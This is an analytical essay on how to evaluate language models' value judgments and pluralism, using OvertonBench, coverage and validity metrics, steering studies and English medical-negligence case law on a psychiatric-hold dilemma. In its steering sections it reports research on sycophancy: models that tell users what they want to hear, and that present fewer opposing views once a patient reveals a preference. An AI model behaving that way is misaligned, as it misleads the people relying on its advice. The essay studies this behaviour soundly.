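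Models usually recommend an option as well as describing the choices. Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and told the models only that they were experienced physicians advising a patient. About 99% of the responses still recommended one option, even though the models usually mention values on both sides. A response can reasonably describe the options and recommend one, provided the recommendation follows from what the patient has said matters to them and not from the model's default priorities.

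### How do researchers score a description?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built OvertonBench, a test in which people say whether a response represents their view. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and 45 concerned subjects such as religion, family and work.

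Each person answered three questions in their own words. For each one, they rated how well the responses of eight models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5, and then voted on at least ten other people's answers. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, then

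$$\text{coverage}(x)=\frac{\text{viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the response covers}}{\text{all viewpoints in } W(x)}$$

The OvertonScore is the average coverage across all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it. On a question about gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The response from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.33. Since 66% of respondents held one of those two viewpoints, its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

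The table gives scores adjusted for differences between the questions, with some reference points.

| | OvertonScore | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covers it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

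The models covered about two in five viewpoints. Only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than a hypothetical response that satisfied just the largest group on every question, and the difference was 0.006.

The groups seem to reflect real differences, since people approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But some groups are tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced an average of 9.6 viewpoints. On a question about universal basic income, the only viewpoint DeepSeek V3 covered belonged to one person, or 1.7% of respondents, and that person's rating counted for a sixth of the model's score on the question. Averages are steadier in large groups. If a large group typically rates a response 3.5, its average will almost never reach 4, while a single person might easily give a 4. The weighted score is therefore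 safer for comparing models, although it gives little weight to real minority views.

Performance also depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and the highest on the others. A model's score on gun control is therefore weak evidence of how well it would explain a psychiatric hold.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the human ratings. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of 11 models, although its priorities were the closest to the doctors' in the study by Chandak and colleagues. Having typical priorities and representing other people's views seem to be separate abilities. The ranking is uncertain, because the predicted score for one of the earlier models was 0.10 too high and Gemini 3 Pro was only 0.035 behind the next model.

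### Does covering more views make a model less neutral?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models' responses. Across seven models and 15 questions, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. They suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, and that there may be a trade-off between neutrality and coverage.

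Seven models are far too few to establish a trade-off. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.89 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or positive.

A larger experiment suggests that a response can present opposing views and still seem fair. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral response as one that both sides of an issue approve of equally, when neither side's approval could rise without lowering the other's. They had 7,434 Americans rate responses on 20 divisive issues. Some responses gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Approval of these responses differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of responses that argued only for the reader's own side.

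The number of views probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Writing fairly about two sides is easier than satisfying nine or ten groups, and a hold-or-discharge decision is closer to the two-sided case. Approval also doesn't show that a text is useful, because nobody in either study had to act on what they read.

Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always rises as a response adds perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group's view may put another group off. The score need not always rise, because it comes from people's own ratings, which could fall if a long response buried their view. But the formula has no direct penalty for length or for views that nobody holds.

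### Coverage without invention

Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If $H$ is the set of views that people support and $M$ is the set in the model's response, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose the doctors defend two courses, a hold and a discharge with a follow-up visit the next day. A response that presents both, plus three that no doctor would defend, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.4. A response that presents only the hold has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. Reporting both numbers reveals the extra courses in the first response and the missing one in the second.

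Validity matters even more when developers train a model to cover more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives and for not repeating themselves. On a test of how well responses matched such perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 when only told to give several views and 46.7 after training.

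As described, neither reward falls if the model adds a distinct view that nobody holds, because the addition doesn't reduce the share of reference perspectives covered or repeat another view. The reference lists also have at least five perspectives for every situation, because a language model added more where there were too few. A model trained this way might learn to give five views where people hold only two. A penalty for unsupported views would discourage that.

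Scoring also requires deciding whether two differently worded views are the same, and models may be unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test based on structured online debates and Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints. An automated judge with this weakness could count paraphrases as separate views.

The reference set may also be incomplete, since a small panel can miss an answer that many doctors support. If the model gives that answer, the formula will count it as invented. Evaluators should show apparently unsupported answers to more experts before penalising the model.

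### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also choose what most people choose and give different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items, so all three look well aligned by that measure.

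For 300 of the items, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. In one item, a person who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models seem to have judged the theft rather than its relevance to the toll.

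On the items about duties and excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When people gave a moral principle for these items, they most often cited keeping promises (26.9%). Models cited it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

The annotators also differed from one another in their reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two annotators shared by the number that either had chosen. On everyday moral questions, the average was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On duties, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. A model's reasons therefore differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's did. The models often departed from people in the same direction, which is better evidence of a difference.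 Still, five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds are a narrow reference, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Even so, the study shows a weakness in tests that record only decisions. Suppose a doctor recommends a hold because the patient recently attempted suicide, and a model recommends it because the patient shouted at staff. The test counts this as agreement. The next patient may shout without having attempted suicide, and the model would recommend a hold that the doctor would reject. An evaluator can look for this by changing one feature of a case at a time and checking whose recommendation changes. This is better evidence than the model's stated reasons, because it depends on what the model does.

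Value profiles address part of the problem by combining decisions from many cases. But a profile built from four broad values can't show whether a model neglects promises, as the models in this study apparently did.

A model that describes the options to a patient also gives reasons for them. One way to test those reasons would be to adapt OvertonBench to experts. The 14 doctors who chose the hold and the six who chose discharge would each rate how well the response gave their own reasons for their choice.

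### Would a jury of models help?

One proposed remedy for a single set of priorities is to consult several models. The best evidence is in the OvertonBench table, where the combined responses of eight models covered 69% of viewpoints, compared with 42% for the best single model. Some of that gain is chance, since any one of the eight responses could get a rating of 4 from a very small group. A user would also have to read all eight, or trust a summary that might leave some views out.

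A jury of models that votes would do less to reproduce the spread. Most models nearly always repeat their answers, so a fixed jury's majority verdict would rarely change either. Everyone would still get one set of priorities, though several models would have set it instead of one.

The choice of jurors also matters. All twelve models in the medical study gave autonomy less weight than the doctors did, so no weighted average of their profiles could reach the doctors' level. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that weighting can't recover a perspective that no component has. They also warn that equal weights depend on how one counts the components. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely disagreed on the medical dilemmas, so a jury that included both would almost give one juror two votes.

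Chandak and colleagues leave open whether juries would give better or more pluralistic advice, and they note the extra cost and delay. The most useful jury would probably show the disagreement instead of settling it. Even then, a patient could easily mistake a statement about models, such as "five of seven models recommend a hold", for the opinion of doctors.

### Steering a model to the patient's values

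Steering is a more direct remedy. The model would ask what matters to the patient and recommend the option that fits. Two patients with the same condition could get different advice, but only if their values differed. In principle, this avoids both the arbitrariness of matching and the uniformity of a single answer.

There is limited evidence that current models can do this well. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-related phrases in their cases, the models' recommendations changed 23% of the time. That rate may be reasonable, because a doctor might also stand by a recommendation after learning that the patient dislikes it. To tell whether 23% is too low, someone would need to give the reversed cases to doctors.

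In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried steering four small open models towards the opinions of 13 American demographic groups. On survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unsteered models chose the target group's answer 29% of the time. A one-line description of the group raised this to 30%, and training on tens of thousands of examples raised it to 41%. The models started closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and training widened that gap.

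The training also changed how readily the models agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or candour, and the changes differed between groups. These changes appeared even when the conversation gave no sign of the user's background. A patient's own account of their values should be a better guide than a group label, because people within any group disagree. But the experiment is a good reason to check what else changes when developers steer a model.

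Wu and Bodhwani warn against counting any change as success, since a model can respond strongly to a condition and still misrepresent it. They compare the model's distance from the intended group before and after steering:

$$\Delta = D(\text{unsteered model},\ \text{group}) - D(\text{steered model},\ \text{group})$$

Suppose 30% of patients who describe themselves as independent would choose discharge. A model that never recommends discharge has a total variation distance of 0.3 from these patients' choices. If the word "independent" makes the model recommend discharge every time, its response to the word increases the distance to 0.7, and $\Delta$ is −0.4.

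For an individual patient, the greater danger is that the model tells them what they want to hear. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split crowd answers to open-ended questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief. A patient who mentions wanting to go home might therefore hear less about the case for staying when they most need to hear it.

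*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can be diverse overall while each user hears only their own opinion. Comparing only the totals can miss this. If 70% of patients leaned towards the hold, 30% leaned against it, and the model agreed with every patient, its answers would match the doctors' 70–30 split.

An evaluator could separate steering from flattery by presenting the same facts with several sets of patient values, then comparing the recommendations and the factual claims separately. A patient's dread of hospitals can reasonably change the recommendation, but it shouldn't change the model's estimate of the suicide risk or remove the case for the hold.

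In an emergency, it may also be unclear which values to use. A patient who demands to leave tonight may have signed a statement last year asking doctors to hold them during a crisis. A steered model can follow either wish, but someone has to decide which one counts.

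## Why should expert opinion decide what is reasonable?

Testing whether a model falls within the range of 25 doctors' opinions assumes that those opinions carry some authority. Training and experience give doctors authority on questions of fact, but their authority on value judgments needs a separate argument, because medical knowledge alone doesn't determine how much a patient's liberty is worth.

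The philosopher John Rawls gave a partial answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by listing the "burdens of judgment", reasons careful and honest people can reach different conclusions. Several apply to the psychiatric hold. The evidence about suicide risk is complex and conflicting. Doctors who agree that safety and liberty both matter can weigh them differently. Words such as "dangerous" have borderline cases. Experience also shapes judgment, so a doctor whose patient died by suicide after discharge may decide differently from one whose patient avoided all care after a frightening hold.

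If Rawls is right, a 14–11 split doesn't show that anyone was careless. But he was explaining why free citizens hold different moral and religious outlooks, and the burdens of judgment he described affect bus drivers as much as doctors. They are a reason to expect a spread of answers from any group, so they don't justify collecting the answers from doctors in particular.

The other half of the argument is that doctors know what the decision involves. Emergency physicians and psychiatrists know what a locked ward is like, how similar patients tend to fare, what care is available after discharge, and what the law and their profession require. They make these decisions repeatedly and are accountable for them. A member of the public might picture the hold as a few restful days or as a prison sentence. If some informed and accountable people still favour each option after reading the case carefully,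 calling either one unreasonable requires a specific reason.

### Are doctors experts on values?

An obvious objection is that expert opinion doesn't make an answer right, since all 25 doctors could favour the hold and be wrong. A defender of the method can accept this, because the claim is only that considered support from informed people is evidence that an answer is defensible. But this support is evidence only if doctors judge the ethical side of a case reasonably well, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has special expertise in ethical judgment.

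In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, has gathered the facts and has plenty of time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. He was thinking mainly of moral philosophers. David Archard took the opposite view in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people grasp just as well.

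Neither view gives doctors much authority over values. Singer's expert needs time and practice in moral argument, which a busy emergency physician may lack, so a hospital ethicist might be a better panellist. If Archard is right, doctors have no more authority on moral questions than their patients. However, part of the advantage Singer describes comes from knowing the facts, and Archard's argument doesn't challenge that part. Doctors therefore deserve deference on what a hold would do to the patient, but they are only one of several groups of thoughtful people who can judge whether the benefit is worth the loss of liberty.

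### How courts have used expert opinion

English judges have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s. When a patient sues a doctor and the expert witnesses disagree about the treatment, the judge has to decide whether the doctor acted reasonably.

The leading case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), concerned a psychiatric patient, John Bolam, who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. *A responsible body of medical men*, an account from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes marked differences among the witnesses. One psychiatrist called it "foolhardy" not to restrain the patient by hand and said he always warned patients of the hazards. Several others saw no need to mention the risk of fracture and thought Bolam's doctor had acted properly.

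The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that one competent body of opinion thinking the decision was wrong does not prove negligence if another supports it.

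The Bolam test closely resembles the rule that a model's answer passes if enough experts defend it. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so both the hold and the discharge pass in the 14–11 case. The judge also didn't specify how few doctors can make up a responsible body. An evaluator has to set that minimum, for example at a tenth of the panel.

Critics can fairly object that almost any answer passes when experts are divided. In roughly three quarters of the cases that Chandak and colleagues used, each option had the support of at least three of the 25 doctors. If an answer needed the support of at least a tenth of the doctors to pass, both options would pass in all of those cases, and a program that tossed a coin would fail in only about one in eight of all cases. Comparing whole value profiles would solve only part of this problem at best, since a coin-tossing program could pass that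 test too. A pass therefore means only that the test found no fault. Similarly, a doctor who is found not negligent may still be mediocre.

### Reasons as well as votes

Forty years after Bolam, the House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had two episodes of severe breathing difficulty, and the doctor responsible did not come. After a third episode, his heart stopped and he suffered brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but she said she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving him without a tube would have been negligent.

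Five experts said that any competent doctor would have used the tube, and three said it would have been inappropriate. The trial judge had some sympathy for the argument that not using it was illogical, but he would not substitute his own view for the experts', and the family lost. The House of Lords upheld the result. It also held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it can withstand logical analysis, though Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected judges to reject it very rarely. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, criticises this reluctance. In other kinds of cases, choosing between competing witnesses is one of a trial judge's main tasks.

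Bolitho implies that an evaluator should collect reasons before counting votes, because nobody can check the logic of the word "discharge" alone. If three of the 11 doctors who chose discharge had overlooked the suicide attempt, their written reasons could reveal it. If they then withdrew their votes, the split would change from 14–11 to 14–8. But a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can easily find its reasons illogical, so Browne-Wilkinson's caution makes sense for evaluators too.

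Courts have occasionally gone further and found a common practice negligent. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the doctor still lost. One appeal judge said that courts must look hard at a gap in professional practice through which doctors knowingly leave patients in grave danger, particularly if the risk is easy and cheap to remove. American judges reached a similar conclusion in the T.J. Hooper case of 1932. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the warning in that case that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

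Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, and adding more members of the same profession won't reveal the mistake. The method can still work if evaluators let outside evidence override the panel. If later studies confirm the Pennsylvania finding that holds make borderline patients less safe, a doctor whose only reason for recommending a hold for such a patient is safety no longer has a valid reason. Evaluators should therefore review the research alongside the votes and repeat the review when the evidence changes.

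### What doctors cannot decide alone

Outside evidence helps less when a profession is wrong about values. The UK Supreme Court judgment *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015) describes a long medical tradition of withholding information from patients. The Hippocratic Corpus advised physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, and about two thousand years later, in 1985, a senior British judge still warned that too much information could harm a patient's health. For much of that time, a panel of doctors might well have endorsed the practice.

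Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was just over five feet tall and was expecting a large baby. For diabetic mothers, there is a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small and she thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. Expert witnesses defended the obstetrician's silence, and the lower courts, applying the Bolam test, found no negligence.

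The Supreme Court disagreed. The level of risk in a birth is a medical question, but the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run. Kerr and Reed objected that using Bolam here would protect differences in practice arising from "divergent attitudes among doctors" about respect for patients, rather than from different schools of medical science. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make a patient aware of a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Limited exceptions apply, such as emergencies in which the patient can't decide.

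Kerr and Reed's reasoning is awkward for range tests such as Chandak and colleagues', which deliberately use cases where doctors differ over values, because it gives professional opinion the weakest claim to decide when doctors differ only in their attitudes. Their ruling is about what patients should be told and leaves the choice of treatment to adults of sound mind, so it doesn't settle whether to hold someone whose ability to decide is in doubt. But when a model advises competent patients, the range of doctors' opinions is the wrong reference for what it may leave out. A model that doesn't mention a risk most patients want to know about can't be defended on the grounds that 20 of 25 doctors wouldn't mention it either.

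In *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional opinion determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that selection, the doctor has to explain the four and their risks but needn't mention the other six.

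An evaluator could divide the work in the same way, asking doctors which options a model may offer and patients which risks it must explain. But the law is more lenient than Overton pluralism. In the McCulloch case, some doctors would have prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs, but the patient's doctor didn't have to mention them because other competent doctors agreed that they weren't a reasonable option for him. A widely used model should arguably mention both options in such a case, since its omissions affect far more patients than one doctor's do.

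### Is the judges' spread wisdom or error?

A model that judged better than every expert would be an outlier, just like a model that judged worse. Two experiments with judges show how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The facts came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as had been true of law students, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like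 the judges, but none worked.

The case had four versions, so only about eight judges received each one. That may be enough to detect a large effect of sympathy, but it is far too few to conclude that precedent doesn't influence judges.

The same researchers later tested GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*, using a case in which a driver injures a friend riding in the car and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. They varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 was legally correct in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges. If there were two laws to choose from, random guessing would have scored about as well as the judges did.

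In passages of *Judge AI* quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran defend human judges, arguing that they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so it must be a worse judge than professionals are, unless students are better. The second argument is weak because students might apply precedent more carefully than experienced judges and still be worse at the rest of the job, such as assessing witnesses.

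The pattern of the judges' departures from the law is better evidence. We would expect merciful departures to favour sympathetic parties, and mistakes to favour both sides and be withdrawn when someone points them out. In the war crimes case, the judges' decisions did favour sympathetic defendants, which is consistent with either mercy or bias. Whether a defendant's sympathetic qualities should count in such an appeal is itself a value judgment.

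Error is more likely in the accident case, because which law applies is largely a technical question. Posner discussed the experiments in an April 2026 lecture, and University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors. Occasional errors may not explain the whole gap, though, and it is hard to know how many of the judges' departures were deliberate without knowing their reasons.

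When the law supplies a correct answer, an evaluator should score the model against that answer and treat the spread among the judges as a measure of how often they get it wrong. When sympathy is a legitimate consideration, the spread is a fairer reference, and GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy would be a real difference between it and the judges.

When it isn't clear which kind of case an outlier answer is, the evaluator should review it rather than give it a failing grade. The evaluator could show experts the model's reasons without revealing the source and ask whether they find those reasons acceptable. A fluent argument can win support for a bad answer, so the experts should also read the strongest argument for the other side.

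Posner gives a separate reason to leave close cases to people. He said in the lecture that he would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin, because people could then argue about the result. Falling within the range of expert opinion doesn't make a model accountable in this way.

### What happens when developers aim for the range?

Publishing an expert range also gives developers a target to train toward. GPT-5.6 Sol moved inside the doctors' range with only a few changed recommendations. There is no sign that OpenAI was aiming for this, but a developer who was might need to change only a few answers, and the model could go on advising other patients as before.

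Secret cases and new panels would make this kind of training harder, but they would not stop models from becoming too similar. If every developer trained towards the centre of the same panel's range, each model would pass, but together the models would vary less than doctors do. Doctors who consult the models might also come to agree with them, and the next panel's range would then partly reflect the models' advice. Evaluators could check for this by asking panel members how often they use AI for such decisions.

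### What do people mean by "reasonable"?

The Bolam test ties reasonableness to what doctors accept in practice, and Bolitho adds a check on whether that practice makes sense. Ordinary people also seem to combine common practice with ideals. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked 48 people recruited online for the reasonable quantity of 20 things, such as calories eaten in a day, and compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal quantities. The mean reasonable answer fell between the average and ideal estimates for 17 of the 20 items, compared with about a third expected by chance. In a later experiment on legal questions, people estimated the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks and the ideal at seven, and considered ten reasonable.

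Tobia and colleagues repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries, using 33 questions. In nine countries, the median reasonable answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85% of the questions, but in India it did so on only 30%. Counting ties makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Without them, the figure was 0% in India, 48.5% in Lithuania, and above half in the other eight countries. Some people in India may have misunderstood the questions, because the data there were odd in other ways. For example, the ideal percentage of schoolchildren who are bullied was higher than the average.

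| Quantity | Respondents | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud events a year at a field near homes | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Loud events a year at a field near homes | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | Brazil | 27.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | Lithuania | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Attorney's fee | Polish lay people | 73 | 40 | 25 |
| Attorney's fee | Polish legal experts | 90 | 50 | 50 |

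Italians accepted twice as many loud events as Americans did, perhaps because they thought such events were more common. If people judge this way, using a lay panel doesn't solve the problem of a profession that has lagged behind. People who believe that most hospitals would hold a certain patient may find holding the patient more reasonable for that reason alone.

The same pattern appeared on 85% of questions among 53 Polish legal experts and on 97% among Polish lay people. The difference is only four questions, and each expert median came from about 18 people because the experts were divided among three conditions.

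These results describe how people use the word "reasonable", but can't show that they are right to use it that way. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, suggests that this intermediate standard is what would remain of people's judgments without biases such as hindsight. If so, asking doctors only what they would do isn't enough, and an evaluator could also ask each doctor what most colleagues would do, what would be ideal and what is reasonable. A choice between holding and discharging a patient has no direct middle position, but a choice about how long to hold them does. If doctors thought that five days was typical and one day ideal, they might well consider three reasonable.

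### Experts, patients or the public?

Professional training can change the standard people apply, as well as what they know, so strong agreement among experts may come from a shared education. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which 99 Americans judged whether a defendant had been negligent. Their judgments depended on whether they read that 10% or 90% of others would have taken the same precaution, but not on whether the precaution was worth its cost. When the researcher tried the materials on a small class of law-and-economics students, nearly all judged by costs and benefits alone. A panel of those students would have had a very narrow range of judgments, and a model that reasoned like most other people could have fallen outside it.

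Lay people have weaknesses too, including hindsight bias. In another study that Tobia and colleagues describe, mock jurors evaluated therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. Of the jurors told that the patient later became violent, 24% considered the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told there was no violence and 9% of those told nothing about the outcome. An evaluator who puts the psychiatric case to the public should therefore leave out what happened to the patient. It would be sensible to leave it out for doctors as well, since hindsight may also affect them.

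People who have been held in hospital know what confinement is like and what it did to their trust in doctors. But they can't tell what would have happened if they had been discharged instead. Those with strong feelings about their treatment, good or bad, may also be more willing to join a panel.

The public has a claim to be heard because a hold is an exercise of legal power, and because taxpayers often fund the beds. A public panel's answers should still be broken down by group. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers about reasonableness were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, and a single public average would hide such a difference.

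The best panel therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| What would a hold probably do to this patient? | Doctors, after a review of the research |
| Which options are medically acceptable? | Doctors |
| Which risks should a model mention? | Patients |
| How much should liberty count against safety? | Doctors, people who have been held, and the public, in separate panels |
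| Who should get the last bed? | The public, with doctors' advice on the consequences |

Suppose 14 of 25 doctors favour the hold, along with 17 of 25 members of the public but only 8 of 25 people who have been held themselves. The combined vote would be 39 to 36, which looks like an ordinary split and hides that most of those who have been held would choose discharge. A model that recommends the hold would match the majority view in two of the three panels. Its developer would have to decide whether that is enough and explain the decision to the people the model advises.
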